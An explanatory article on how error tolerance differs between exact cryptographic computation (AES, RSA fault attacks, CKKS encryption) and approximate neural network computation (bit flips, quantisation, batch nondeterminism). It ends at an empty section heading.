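# Exact and approximate computation: using and limiting neural networks' tolerance of error in cryptography and security

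## Why one wrong bit ruins a signature and usually not a network's answer

The result of an exact computation is useless unless every bit is right, while the result of an approximate computation only has to be close enough to the ideal one. Cryptography, the craft of ciphers and digital signatures, is almost entirely exact computation. Neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, compute approximately. A network holds millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and usually gives the same answer when they are slightly off. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir, Gerault and colleagues describe cryptography, which maps bit strings to bit strings, and deep learning, which maps real numbers to real numbers, as two large fields with almost no overlap so far.

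The fields meet when someone wants to use cryptography to protect a network. A hospital may want a company's network to read its scans without letting the company see them. A customer who rents computing power may want evidence that the machines ran the right network. In both cases, the computing resources required depend heavily on error tolerance, which is how much a network's internal numbers can change before its answer becomes unacceptable. Attackers can also exploit this tolerance.

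### One bit in a cipher

The cipher AES (Advanced Encryption Standard) uses a secret key to turn one block of 128 bits into another. Its designers wanted small changes to spread, a property cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Ideally, changing one bit of the plaintext or the key changes about half the ciphertext bits on average (Mooney, 2025, *Cryptography Part VIII*, a Georgia Tech lecture). Under the strict definition in *Detecting Avalanche Effect in Adversarial Settings* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), flipping any single input bit changes each output bit with probability 0.5. The expected number of changed bits is therefore half the output length, or 64 for AES.

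Half of the output bits should change, because any other share would help an attacker. If only a tenth changed, similar inputs would have visibly similar outputs. If all of them changed, the second output would be the first with every bit reversed, which is just as easy to predict.

The test values in BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, allow a check by hand. Under an all-zero key, an input block with only its first bit set to 1 and a block with only its first two bits set to 1 produce outputs that differ in 68 bits. Setting the third bit of the second block to 1 as well changes 59 bits of its output. Both counts are within the normal range for the number of heads in 128 coin tosses.

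AES gets this effect by repeating simple steps in rounds. One step replaces each byte with another from a fixed nonlinear table, and two linear steps, ShiftRows and MixColumns, spread a change in one byte to other bytes. After two rounds, one input bit can influence the whole block, but Mooney notes that two rounds are not strong. AES uses 10 to 14 rounds, depending on the key length.

An error in the middle of the calculation spreads just as a changed input does. If one bit in memory flips during an early round, the remaining rounds scatter the damage over the whole block. If the flip comes after the last round, only one bit of the ciphertext is wrong, but a receiver who decrypts it with AES still gets 128 bits of nonsense.

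### One faulty signature

An error in a signature can expose the signer's private key. This makes it more serious than an error in encryption, which corrupts a block of data that the sender can transmit again.

In the signature scheme RSA, the signer picks two secret primes p and q and publishes their product N together with a number e. The signer also uses the primes to compute a private number d. The signature on a message m is s = m^d mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone can check the signature by computing s^e mod N, which must equal m. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute d and forge signatures, so real systems use an N hundreds of digits long to make it hard to factor.

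Small numbers are enough to illustrate the attack. Let p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3, so that N = 55. The private number is d = 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. The message is m = 2.

Most implementations compute the signature, 2^27 mod 55, in two halves, one modulo 5 and the other modulo 11, and then combine them using the Chinese remainder theorem. For numbers of realistic size, this is about four times faster than computing the signature directly. The half modulo 5 is 3 and the half modulo 11 is 7. The only number between 0 and 54 with those two remainders is 18. It passes the check because 18^3 = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

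Now suppose the processor slips in the second half and produces 8 instead of 7. The number with remainder 3 modulo 5 and remainder 8 modulo 11 is 8, and so the signer sends out 8. The check fails, because 8^3 = 512 leaves 17 and not 2. But an attacker who knows the message can compute the greatest common divisor

gcd(8^3 − 2, 55) = gcd(510, 55) = 5,

and 5 is one of the secret primes. The other is 55 / 5 = 11, and d follows exactly as it did for the signer.

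The trick works because the faulty signature is still correct modulo 5. That makes 8^3 − 2 a multiple of 5, but the error modulo 11 keeps it from being a multiple of 11, so its greatest common divisor with N is 5. The size of the error does not matter, because any of the ten wrong values modulo 11 would have exposed the same prime. Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor quickly even when N is enormous.

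*On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) introduced the attack, using a correct and a faulty signature on the same message. In the example above, gcd(18 − 8, 55) is also 5. Arjen Lenstra then pointed out that the faulty signature and the message are enough. The expanded journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), also covers RSA without the split into halves. Without the split, an attacker needs roughly a thousand faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit N, so the split that speeds up signing is also what lets an attacker factor N from a single error.

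In 2001 Boneh and colleagues still called their attacks theoretical and knew of no published physical experiment. In *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices*, Ryan, He and colleagues (2023) looked for faulty signatures in traffic of SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. Among 1.2 billion RSA signatures, they found about 594,000 invalid ones, of which 4,962 revealed a private key, exposing 189 different keys in all. Nobody had tampered with the devices; the researchers suspect failing hardware. Fewer than one in a hundred invalid signatures revealed a key, which is unsurprising because the attack works only when one half of the computation is wrong and the other is correct.

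An eavesdropper on SSH does not know the whole signed message, so earlier researchers had thought such keys were safe from passive listening. Ryan and colleagues replaced the greatest common divisor with a lattice method, which works when all but one small part of the message is known. In their tests, it took less than 0.2 seconds per signature.

As a remedy, Boneh and colleagues advised the signer to verify each signature before sending it, which takes little computation. The widely used library OpenSSL does this, but the vulnerable devices that Ryan and colleagues identified did not.

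### What a network does with a small error

In the usual neural network design, which Shamir and colleagues also use, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies an activation function to each sum. A common one is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A single sum with inputs 0.8 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1 gives 1.1, which ReLU passes on unchanged. If the first input is off by 0.01, the sum is off by 0.02. With weights 1 and −2, the sum is −0.2 and ReLU returns 0. The same error of 0.01 then has no effect on the output, because −0.19 is also negative. Weights can enlarge an error, and many layers can enlarge it many times, but a sufficiently small error in the input always produces a small error in the output. AES lacks this property because no change to its input is small.

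The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and in the simplest case the network's answer is the one with the highest score. An error in the scores therefore matters only if it changes which one is highest. Suppose a network that sorts pictures gives 2.3 to "cat", 1.9 to "fox" and −0.4 to "lorry". The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, here 0.4. If every score is off by less than 0.2, "cat" stays above 2.1 and "fox" stays below it, so the answer cannot change. In general, errors smaller than half the margin cannot change the answer. Larger errors may also leave it unchanged, for instance when they raise all the scores by the same amount.

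The margin between the two best scores depends on the input, though. For a blurred picture, the scores might be 2.30 and 2.29, so an error of 0.01 can change the answer. Language models are more vulnerable to such errors than image classifiers because they choose text one word fragment at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. If an error changes one close choice, the rest of the text can change too.

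### How the numbers are stored

Computers store real numbers in a limited number of bits, so they have to round them. A fixed-point number is a real number multiplied by a fixed scaling factor, rounded, and stored as an integer. With a factor of 256, the score 2.3 becomes 588.8, which the computer rounds to 589, representing about 2.3008. The rounding error is at most half of 1/256, or about 0.002, whatever the size of the number.

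A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the leading digits. It resembles scientific notation in base two, so 2.3 is 1.15 × 2^1. The format covers very large and very small numbers, and its rounding error scales with the size of the number. Because the computer rounds after each operation, two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders can disagree in the last digits.

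Neural networks tolerate approximate arithmetic well, and cryptographers mostly avoid it. Falcon, a digital signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST has selected for standardisation, is an exception because it needs fractional numbers. Testers normally validate cryptographic software with known-answer tests, which feed it fixed inputs and compare the outputs bit by bit with published ones. *Black-box validation of Falcon key generation under numerical instability* (Bros, Celi and colleagues, 2026) explains that such tests require exact reproducibility, which Falcon's arithmetic does not guarantee. It proposes a validation procedure for key generation that accepts every correct implementation but is strict enough to rule out differences that would harm security. PQShield's *Falcon without floating-point* describes a version that uses fixed-point numbers. Some cryptography therefore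 does use approximate computation, but allowing even a little of it into a signature scheme took special work.

Quantisation stores a network's weights or activations (the outputs of its layers) with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, a natural step is 1/127. A weight of 0.3 then becomes 38, which stands for 38/127, or about 0.2992. Rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004, and the model takes a quarter of the memory it would with 32-bit numbers.

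The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step, and flipping the highest changes it by 128. The range is far wider in floating-point numbers, where flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit 0.5 changes the value to roughly 1.7 × 10^38. A network usually survives one wrong bit because most bits have little effect, and attackers who flip bits in stored weights target the bits that have a large effect.

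Cryptographic systems can introduce another kind of error because they calculate modulo a fixed number, much as three hours after eleven on a clock is two. If a system works modulo 65,536, reads the results as integers from −32,768 to 32,767, and uses a scaling factor of 256, it can represent values from −128 to just under 128. Adding 120 and 10 gives 130, which wraps round to −126. That is an error of 256, compared with around 0.002 for the rounding errors above.

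Multiplication reaches the limit sooner because the product carries the scaling factor twice. The numbers 2.3 and 1.9 are stored as 589 and 486, and their product is 286,254. Dividing that by 256 × 256 gives about 4.37, the correct answer. Modulo 65,536, however, the product becomes 24,110, which represents about 0.37. Engineers must therefore choose a modulus larger than any intermediate value, or scale values down before they grow too large. The error from wrapping is usually too large for a network to tolerate, unlike the error from rounding.

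### Cryptography that computes

Three techniques let people compute with data they cannot see, or trust results they did not compute. All three use exact integer arithmetic, so a network must first be converted to integer calculations.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted values without the key. The user encrypts an input, the server runs the network on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the result. The ciphertexts are long lists of integers modulo a large number.

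Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking shares held by different parties, who compute on them together. For example, modulo 1,000, the number 7 can become the shares 412 and 595, neither of which reveals anything alone. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares, but multiplying them requires extra data or messages between the parties.

A proof of correct computation is data that a server sends with its result to show that it ran the agreed program. The server writes the run as a system of equations, commonly modulo a large prime, and the user can check the proof with much less work than repeating the run. An equation is false whether its two sides differ by one or by a million.

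Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing both allow private inference, in which the party running the network does not see the input, and often the user does not see the weights either.

### Random, chosen and key-dependent error

The danger of an error depends as much on its source as on its size. Random error is error nobody chose, such as rounding or a stray bit flip. Chosen error is error an attacker places and sizes to do the most harm. Key-dependent error has a value that carries information about a secret key.

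A network that tolerates random error may fail badly under chosen error of the same size. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 terms, each off by 0.0001. If the signs of the errors are random, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total error is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, far below the 0.2 that the picture sorter could tolerate. An attacker who makes all the errors positive raises the score by 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. This lifts "fox" from 1.9 to 2.9 and changes the answer, although no single term is any further off than before. A test with random noise measures the typical case and will almost never find the worst case that an attacker looks for.

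The same gap exists in exact computation. *Bug Attacks* (2008) contrasts random faults with a permanent flaw in a processor that an attacker triggers by choosing the input. The flaw might go unnoticed through years of ordinary use, but in some cases an attacker can retrieve the full key with a single chosen ciphertext.

A key-dependent error can reveal the secret key even when it is tiny and leaves the answer unchanged. In the RSA example, the slip from 7 to 8 was random, but it made the finished signature wrong by 18 − 8 = 10, a multiple of the secret prime 5. Any other slip in that half of the computation would also have made the signature wrong by a multiple of 5. Something similar can happen when a network runs under homomorphic encryption. The CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song) scheme returns approximate results, and the tiny error in a decrypted score depends partly on the secret key. "Cat"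 still wins by 0.4, but an attacker who sees enough of the score's digits may be able to work out the key from them.

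## Measuring how much error a network tolerates

Errors in the scores smaller than half the margin cannot change a network's answer. To apply this rule, engineers need to know how large the margins are on real inputs and how far the scores move when a value inside the network is slightly wrong. They can't read either number off the weights, so they deliberately introduce errors into the network and observe when its answers change.

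### Injecting errors

The experiment starts with an error model, a precise description of the errors to introduce. To model rounding, the engineer runs the network in a less precise number format. To model noise, the engineer adds a random number of some typical size to every output of a layer. To model memory faults, the engineer flips each stored bit with a small fixed probability. The error model has to match the error expected in use, because a network that tolerates noise of 0.01 on every activation may still fail when one exponent bit flips.

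To find which layers need accurate arithmetic, the engineer injects the error into one layer at a time and increases it until answers change. In a final run, the engineer injects the error into all layers at once, as happens in practice. The drop in accuracy measures the damage so far. The undamaged network's margins, the gaps between its two highest scores on each input, show how much more error the network can tolerate. If no score moves by more than 0.1, only inputs with a margin below 0.2 can get a different answer, and the engineer can count those inputs.

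Testing with random errors requires many trials, and the worst trials matter as much as the average. If an error rate ruins the network in 5% of trials, an engineer who runs ten trials has a 60% chance of seeing no failure. Even after a thousand trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

### How an error travels through the layers

A layer multiplies its input x, a row of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. If the weights are off by dW, the output becomes

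x(W + dW) = xW + x dW,

so it shifts by x dW. When a single weight is wrong, a single output moves, by the error in the weight times the input number that it multiplies. An error of 0.1 in a weight shifts the output by 0.02 if that input is 0.2, and by 0.6 if it is 6.

The later layers then pass the shift on. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch anything. ReLU never enlarges a shift, because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot move two numbers further apart. For an error in the first layer of a network with L layers, this gives

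shift in the scores ≤ ‖x dW‖ × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₃‖ × … × ‖W_L‖,

where ‖x dW‖ is the length of the first shift and the other factors are spectral norms. The bound holds for every input and every error, including errors chosen by an attacker. For deep networks it is also close to useless. If each norm is 3, twenty later layers could enlarge the shift 3.5 billion times.

The bound is loose because it multiplies worst cases that need not occur together. Suppose W₂ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, and W₃ does the opposite. Both norms are 3, so the bound allows ninefold growth, but together the two matrices multiply each coordinate by 0.3. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says this product is arguably the most popular bound for large networks but can be far too cautious. For one image network in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*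 (2022), the product was 727, while the largest growth measured on actual images was 19.28. The true maximum lies between the two, since the sample images may not include the worst input.

Transformers, the networks behind present-day language models, show a much wider gap. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million weights while limiting the norms. When they guaranteed that no change to the input could grow more than tenfold, the model predicted only 21% of tokens (word fragments) correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Yet the largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so it was operating nowhere near the worst case.

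For rounding, a sharper estimate is possible. Every layer rounds, so every layer adds new error to what it receives. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) writes this as a recurrence: take the relative error so far, add the error of the matrix product, multiply by the layer's sensitivity, and add the error of the activation function. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derived a version for transformers, whose layers add their result to their input instead of replacing it:

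relative error ≲ ε × Σ (M_l / ‖X_L‖) × (1 + ρ_{l+1}) × … × (1 + ρ_L).

The sum runs over the layers l. ε is the relative rounding error of the number format, M_l measures how much rounding error layer l creates, ‖X_L‖ is the size of the final output, and ρ_k measures how sensitive the part that layer k adds is to changes in the layer's input. The "1" in each factor comes from the part of the input that passes through unchanged.

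Baek tested the estimate on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and it rose and fell with the measured error in all 18 runs. It was weaker at ranking the layers, with an average rank correlation of 0.362, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. An engineer can therefore use the estimate to decide which layers to test first, but still has to test them.

The measured rounding errors are small. In Baek's experiments, after a numerical adjustment to a few layers, GPT-2's final values in low precision differed from a 32-bit reference by about 0.12%. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding bugs in large training runs, relies on rounding errors staying small. In its tests, which went up to 128 layers, about the depth of the largest Llama 3 model, the relative errors stayed within a small multiple of the format's precision. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*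 (2025), Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues derive worst-case rounding bounds for transformers, but describe such bounds as conservative compared with average-case ones.

### When one random bit ruins a model

Random bit flips occasionally cause severe failures that averages hide. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The model has about 85 million such weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The undamaged model scored about 25, and they counted anything above 100 as a collapse.

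Most of the 500 trials stayed close to normal, but 26 collapsed, and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442. Liu and Chen took a few representative collapses and narrowed down the flipped bits until they found single bits that could each ruin the model. Flipping the top bit of one weight in an early layer raised the perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. If each collapse came from one such bit, the failure rate of 5.2% would imply that the model has around 180 such bits among some 680 million.

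The formula x dW explains why these bits do so much damage. In the traced cases, the damaged weights all multiplied the same input, channel 706 of the layer, which reached a magnitude of about 6 while the channels around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flipped bit therefore did about 30 times as much damage there as it would have done in a neighboring channel. Larger models have the same weakness. One flipped bit raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5 to about 21,800, and another raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 6 to 428,000. In both models, the damaged weight multiplied the channel with the highest peak in its layer.

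### Spreading the large channels

Liu and Chen's remedy is to rotate the inputs of each layer so that no channel stands out. A rotation matrix Q changes directions but not lengths, and multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ changes nothing. So

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

where X holds the inputs for all tokens. The engineer computes the new weights QᵀW once, in advance, and stores them in place of W. When the model runs, it only has to rotate the inputs. In exact arithmetic the output is the same as before, although rounding the new weights to 8 bits changes it slightly.

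The rotation turns each pair of channels (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). A pair with values 6 and 0.2 becomes 4.38 and 4.10. Each further round doubles the number of channels that share the large value and divides each share by √2. After nine rounds, 512 channels carry about 6/√512 ≈ 0.27 each, which is close to the ordinary level. Shares from several large channels can still add up in one channel, so some rotated values can exceed 0.27.

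Engineers already use a plain rotation of this kind, the Hadamard rotation, to make models easier to quantise. Liu and Chen's version mixes the large channels through more rounds than the small ones, which saves computation. They compared both rotations with unprotected models in 1,000 random-flip trials on each of four other models, at the same error rate.

| Model | Collapses, unprotected | Worst perplexity, unprotected | Worst, Hadamard rotation | Worst, Liu and Chen's rotation |
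|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 15.49 | 15.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 12.21 | 12.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 6.35 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 8.39 | 8.43 |

No collapses occurred with either rotation. For the first three models, the drop from one or two collapses in a thousand to none could be luck. The improvement for Qwen2.5-7B is beyond doubt, and the worst perplexities also improved for all four models. But the new rotation did no better than the old one against random flips.

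However, Liu and Chen's rotation was faster. On an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, it slowed the reading of a prompt by 5% to 14%, compared with 14% to 68% for the Hadamard rotation. It slowed the writing of new tokens by 0.5% to 10% and needed less than 0.6% extra storage. It also helped small models survive more flips when an attacker chose the bits. Without protection, the eight models that Liu and Chen attacked collapsed after 2 to 18 chosen flips. With the rotation, six survived all 100 flips in the test, and the other two collapsed after 79 and 99.

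Reproducing a known one-bit failure in a rotated model took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes. Those counts are for one attack method, and a better one might need fewer. The rotation also protects only the large weight matrices. An attacker who can reach the scaling factors that convert the stored integers back into real numbers can damage many weights at once.

### Why the same model gives different answers

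Even an undamaged language model can answer the same question differently at different times. Some of this variation is intended, because chatbots usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. But the answers still vary when the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the highest-scoring token.

They come from the order of addition. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with only 7 mantissa bits. Just above 1, BF16 numbers come in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the sum starts at 1, it rounds back to 1 after each small number is added. If the small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. In the 32-bit format FP32, which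 has 23 mantissa bits, both orders give the same result.

The order changes because of how servers divide work. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, has many cores that calculate in parallel. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute its own sums from start to finish, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums between them and combines the parts at the end. A user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

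*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects a popular explanation that results vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical bits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise treats batch size as the source of the variation on a single GPU. Between machines, differences in the type and number of GPUs also change the order of addition.

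Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

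Services seldom accept that tradeoff, so honest runs still differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens match when a second party repeats a run with the same random seed. Anyone who checks a provider this way needs an acceptance threshold that allows for the remaining mismatches.

### What low precision costs on long answers

One changed token can change the final answer in a long chain of reasoning, though a different word for Feynman's birthplace hardly matters. To measure how often this affects results, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and repeated everything in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,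 which writes out long solutions, and the ordinary one is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Reasoning model: accuracy (percentage points) | Reasoning model: length (tokens) | Ordinary model: accuracy (percentage points) | Ordinary model: length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.71 | 211 |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 0 | 48 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

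Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so a 9-point spread means that two or three problems change between right and wrong when the hardware changes. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 varied by only about 1 point. But the individual answers were no more stable, with over 90% diverging somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

These figures show how much a score depends on the machine, but not that BF16 makes a model worse on average. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the reasoning model's tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, its BF16 accuracy varied by only 0.37 points between settings. Low precision mostly hurts people who need a particular answer to be repeatable, such as a researcher comparing two models on a single run of each.

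The obvious fix is to use FP32, but according to Yuan and colleagues this doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. Budzinskiy and colleagues note that developers of the largest models similarly mix precisions, aggressively quantising the inputs to multiplications but keeping the running sums and nonlinear functions in wider formats.

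### Checking only the near-ties

Yuan and colleagues also looked at the points where two runs diverged. In one example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. If runs diverge only at such near-ties, not all of the calculation needs higher precision.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, built a system on that idea. They first measured how often batching changes a token, counting only the steps before two runs diverge, since after that the runs are continuing different texts. Across five models and three sets of problems, batching changed the token at between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps. The rate was 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. For the reasoning model in the table above it was 1.16%, or one token in 86, so an answer thousands of tokens long will almost certainly diverge.

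Long answers are fragile mainly because each new token is another chance of a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the fragility to small errors that accumulate from token to token, but Chu and colleagues found evidence against this when they tracked the error in the intermediate results that a model stores for each token and reuses later. The error stayed flat until the first changed token, then jumped about fortyfold in a single step for Llama-3.1-8B.

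MarginGate runs the model in BF16 as usual and checks the margin at every step. If the margin is below a set threshold, a slower routine with a fixed order of addition recalculates that step. If the two results differ, MarginGate keeps the recalculated token and replaces the stored intermediate results for that position. Earlier positions need no repair because the error has not accumulated.

On Llama-3.1-8B, checking 18.56% of steps made every output identical to the reference. It added 29.0% to the running time, compared with 64.6% for LLM-42, an earlier system that checks every token, and 354% for LayerCast. Chu and colleagues got identical outputs on MATH500, the same set they used to choose the threshold, and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model may write.

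The half-margin rule gave Chu and colleagues too low a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest shift they measured in any leading score was 0.91, so a threshold of 1.81 should have caught every change. But 1.7% of the outputs still differed from the reference at 2.0, and all of them matched only at 4.0. The prompts used to measure the shifts had presumably missed the largest ones. An engineer who measures error tolerance on a sample of inputs needs to leave a similar allowance for larger shifts on other inputs.

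The savings also depend on how common near-ties are. Qwen2.5-14B needed checks on 15.05% of steps, but the reasoning model needed them on 49.50%, with a threshold of 16. Those checks added 84.5% to its running time, more than the 72.0% that checking every token would have added.

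## Rounding numbers that are encrypted or secret-shared

Private inference works on fixed-point numbers, and the product of two such numbers contains the scaling factor twice. A step that cryptographers call truncation removes the extra factor by dividing the product by the scaling factor and dropping the remainder.

Without truncation, the fractional bits soon take up most of the integer that stores the number. *SIRNN* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2021) describes 12 fractional bits as a common setting. The product of two such numbers has 24 fractional bits, and multiplying by the weights of three more layers raises this to 36, 48 and then 60. A 64-bit integer then has 4 bits left for the sign and the whole part.

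An ordinary processor truncates a number with one instruction that shifts its bits to the right. In private inference, however, nobody can see the bits. A server can add and multiply hidden numbers, but dropping digits is neither operation. Floating-point numbers would avoid the problem but require much more communication. According to *SoK*, a survey of truncation methods by Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025), the best protocol for adding two secret-shared floating-point numbers needs 49 rounds of messages, while adding fixed-point numbers needs none.

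### Encrypting a number with CKKS

The homomorphic scheme CKKS solves the problem by accepting approximate results. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) describes its steps. The user starts with a list of up to N/2 numbers, where N is a power of two and usually in the thousands. An inverse Fourier transform turns the list into a polynomial with N coefficients. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so one operation on a ciphertext handles thousands of numbers. The user then multiplies the coefficients by a scaling factor Δ and rounds them to integers, which introduces the first small error.

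Encryption deliberately adds a second error, a small amount of random noise, because without it an attacker could compute the key. The security of CKKS rests on a problem called learning with errors. Exact linear equations are easy to solve for an unknown key, but if each equation is off by a small random amount, no known method solves large sets of them in a reasonable time.

A toy version with single numbers in place of polynomials shows the principle. Let the secret key be s = 7, and let all calculations be modulo one billion. To encrypt 3.142 with Δ = 1,000, the user takes the integer 3,142, adds a noise of 2, picks a random number a = 415,926,535, and computes

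b = 3,144 − 7 × 415,926,535 mod 1,000,000,000 = 88,517,399.

The ciphertext is the pair (b, a). Decryption computes b + 7a, which gives 3,144, representing 3.144. The noise remains in the last digit. A real key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, since anyone could guess a key as small as 7.

In the full scheme, the noise in a fresh ciphertext is e·u + e₀ + e₁·s, where s is the secret key and the other letters are small random polynomials. Because the last term contains the key, publishing a decrypted result can be dangerous, as a later section explains.

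### Multiplying and rescaling

The numbers 3.14159 and 2.71828, again with a scaling factor of 1,000, become 3,142 and 2,718. Their product is 8,539,956. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 8,540, which represents 8.540. The true product is about 8.5397, so the error is about 0.0003.

Now suppose that encryption adds a noise of 2 to the first number and −1 to the second. The product is 3,144 × 2,717 = 8,542,248, which rounds to 8.542. Multiplication scales each noise by the other number, so the result is too high by 2 × 2.718 − 1 × 3.142, or about 2.3 thousandths.

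The server does this without seeing any of the numbers. Decrypting a ciphertext (c₀, c₁) means computing c₀ + c₁s, so the product of two ciphertexts has to satisfy

(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s².

The server can compute the three coefficients without knowing s. It then uses an encryption of s², which the user has published in advance, to reduce the three coefficients back to two. This step, called key switching, adds a little more noise.

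The server still has to bring the scaling factor back from 1,000,000 to 1,000. Suppose the product is in the ciphertext (144,344,725, 123,456,789). With the key 7, this decrypts to 1,008,542,248, or 8,542,248 modulo one billion. The server divides both parts by 1,000, rounds them to (144,345, 123,457), and from then on works modulo one million. Decryption now gives

144,345 + 7 × 123,457 = 1,008,544,

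which is 8,544 modulo one million, or 8.544. This operation is called rescaling. It works because dividing every term in the decryption equation by 1,000 also divides the modulus by 1,000. The rounding adds an error of its own, and since decryption multiplies part of that error by the key, the key has to consist of small numbers.

| Source of error in the toy example | Size |
|---|---|
| Rounding the inputs to three decimals | 0.0002 |
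| Encryption noise | 0.0023 |
| Rounding the ciphertext during rescaling | 0.0018 |
| Total | 0.0043 |

The picture sorter in the first section has a margin of 0.4, so it could tolerate errors of up to 0.2 in each score. One multiplication adds only a small fraction of that, but later layers can enlarge the error. A larger scaling factor reduces the error because the noise stays in the last few digits. With a factor of one million, the same noise would cause a total error of about 0.000004.

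Kern and colleagues divide the difference between an encrypted network's output and the original's into two parts. One is the error from encryption, and the other is the error from replacing activation functions with polynomials, which the next section covers. Engineers can bound the encryption error before they run anything. They start with the largest possible error in each input and go through the planned operations one by one, adding up how much each can increase it.

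### Levels and bootstrapping

Rescaling reduced the toy modulus from one billion to one million. Multiplying again, say 8.544 × 2, would give 17,088,000 before rescaling, which exceeds the new modulus and would wrap around. Each additional successive multiplication therefore requires a starting modulus with three more digits.

CKKS allows for this with a chain of moduli. The starting modulus is a product q₀ × q₁ × … × q_L of factors about as large as Δ, and each rescaling removes one of them. The number of factors that can still be removed is the ciphertext's level. Multiplying an encrypted activation by an unencrypted weight also uses up a level, but addition does not. A longer chain makes every operation slower. It also weakens the encryption unless the engineer increases N, which slows the computation further.

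If the network is fixed, an engineer can count its multiplications and choose a chain that is just long enough. The alternative for deep networks is bootstrapping, in which the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, as Mann, Weinert and colleagues explain in their survey *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*. This removes accumulated noise in an exact scheme, but not in CKKS, where the noise has already merged with the last digits of the message. Bootstrapping in CKKS restores the levels instead, but it is slow and adds a small error.

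### What an exact scheme needs instead

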